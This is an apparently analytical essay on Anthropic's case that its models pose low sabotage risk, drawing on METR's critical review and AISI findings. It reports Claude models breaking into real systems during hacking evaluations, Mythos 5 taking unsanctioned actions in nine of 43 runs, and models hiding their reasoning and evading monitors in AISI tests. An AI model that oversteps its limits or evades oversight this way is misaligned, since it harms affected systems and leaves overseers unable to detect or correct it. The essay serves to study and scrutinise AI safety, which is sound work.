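| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Capability |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Propensity: models seem overeager to finish tasks but have shown no hidden aims |
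| 3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Propensity |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | Propensity, and capability because a model would have to get many things right |
| 5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Safeguards |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Safeguards |
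| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | Whether Anthropic's eight routes to harm cover the important ones |
| 8. The risk that someone deliberately builds in misalignment is low | Human motives and safeguards |

Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight it uses to evaluate and control its models. The claim that models lack this ability supports most of the other claims. Much of the evidence for good propensities is that nobody has seen severe misalignment, and this is informative only if the models could not have hidden it. Monitoring is also less likely to work on a model with covert capabilities. If Anthropic is wrong about these capabilities, it could be underestimating several quantities in the formula at once.

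Anthropic gives four lines of evidence against pervasive misalignment: experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained misaligned models, the training process, and the alignment assessment. It says that each makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and concludes from all four that it is "very unlikely".

Several pieces of moderate evidence can justify a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the initial chance of pervasive misalignment is 20%, or odds of one to four, and that each piece of evidence cuts the odds to a third of their previous value. Four independent pieces would reduce the chance to about 0.3%. If the four overlapped so much that they counted as only one, the chance would still be nearly 8%. And if a model that hid its aims well would have produced all four results anyway, the evidence would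 barely reduce the chance that such a model exists.

Anthropic itself acknowledged some of these problems: its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believed, they might recognise tests more often, and abilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow. It had also become less confident in the evidence from its experiments because OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face.

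### What experience in use can show

Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably try to cause harm more than once, that many of its attempts would happen where the company monitors it, and that the company would notice at least one. A long period of use without known sabotage would then be good evidence that the model is not attempting any.

The quality of the evidence depends on how carefully Anthropic looks for incidents, and in 2026 it was slow to notice some serious ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking evaluations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One case, from January 2026, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic rated the risk from Opus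 4.6 in February but did not discover this case until August.

An initial search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed that case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other incident as serious. This is much better evidence than the earlier lack of reports. But a search for internet access would probably miss subtler sabotage, such as a slightly distorted experiment.

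The incidents also show that a model may do real damage, even without hidden aims, if it mistakes the real world for a simulation.

AISI deliberately allowed internet access in the July tests that contributed to Anthropic's higher rating. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic had not reviewed the transcripts when it published its August risk report, although the incident was relevant to its claim that known misalignment would do little harm. It published the alignment assessment in late October.

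### METR's October review

In a review for METR, Jurkovic and colleagues assessed Anthropic's August argument. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

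METR can consistently agree with the rating and reject much of Anthropic's case for it. But the rating is much more fragile on METR's view, because most of the reassurance would be gone if a new model turned out to be more capable than expected, whereas on Anthropic's view good propensities and safeguards would still offer protection. And if Anthropic might have reached the same rating when the risk was higher, the rating itself is only weak evidence that the risk is low.

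METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These examples suggested that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. This is a reason to take the criticism seriously, although the review was relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions. After Anthropic's feedback, METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions.

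### Models are becoming harder to monitor

Companies often use one AI model to monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026), based partly on 25 expert interviews, examined how capability advances might weaken this oversight. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

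AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on its pre-release tests of frontier models. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to. In some simulated tests, recent models also went undetected by a monitor more often. AISI says other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

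These findings matter for Anthropic's argument. In the pilot, Anthropic expected that Opus 4 would have to reason openly to carry out many complex kinds of sabotage, and in February it still relied on limits to hidden reasoning. As those limits weaken, a transcript with no sign of sabotage becomes weaker evidence that there was none. However, AISI instructed the models to conceal their reasoning or escape, so the results mainly show what models can do, not that models in ordinary use are secretly working against their developers.

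### What has to replace inability

Anthropic wrote in the pilot that its low risk rating depended on the model's limited capabilities, its lack of consistent dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and monitoring and security. Substantially weakening any one of these could substantially increase the risk. As models become more capable, developers can no longer rely on limited capabilities, and earlier models become a less useful guide. A developer then needs either much better evidence about the model's goals, or safeguards that would work even if those goals were bad.

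Evidence about a model's goals is hard to get. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on an alignment benchmark only because training taught it to do well on that benchmark.

Safeguards are easier to test, because researchers can assume the worst about a model's intentions and see whether it can get past the safeguards. The results still depend on the model's ability, since safeguards that stop one model may fail against a stronger one. Testers would also have to make a serious effort to draw out the model's ability to evade them, or a low score would be weak evidence that it can't.

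A developer can also limit the model's affordances by keeping it away from work where sabotage could do great damage, or by having people check that work closely. Either measure reduces the risk whatever the model's goals are, but gives up some of the speed that makes the model valuable. It would also reverse the trend inside Anthropic of models doing more of the work.

Cotra argues that the evidence should be public, because nobody can develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. Anthropic's reports have helped somewhat. Mowshowitz wrote on thezvi that he had been wrong to be sceptical of them, because the company voluntarily disclosed alarming facts. Outside reviewers can also compare companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk from misaligned agents inside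 their own organisations.

Anthropic wrote the 2025 pilot as practice for models that would cross its threshold for automated AI research. In November 2026, it declared the current threshold met because of future models, which will probably be better at long, complex work than the ones METR considered too limited to pose a high risk. If Anthropic cannot show that these future models' goals are safe or that its safeguards would stop them, it will have to restrict their work, delay them or give them a higher rating.
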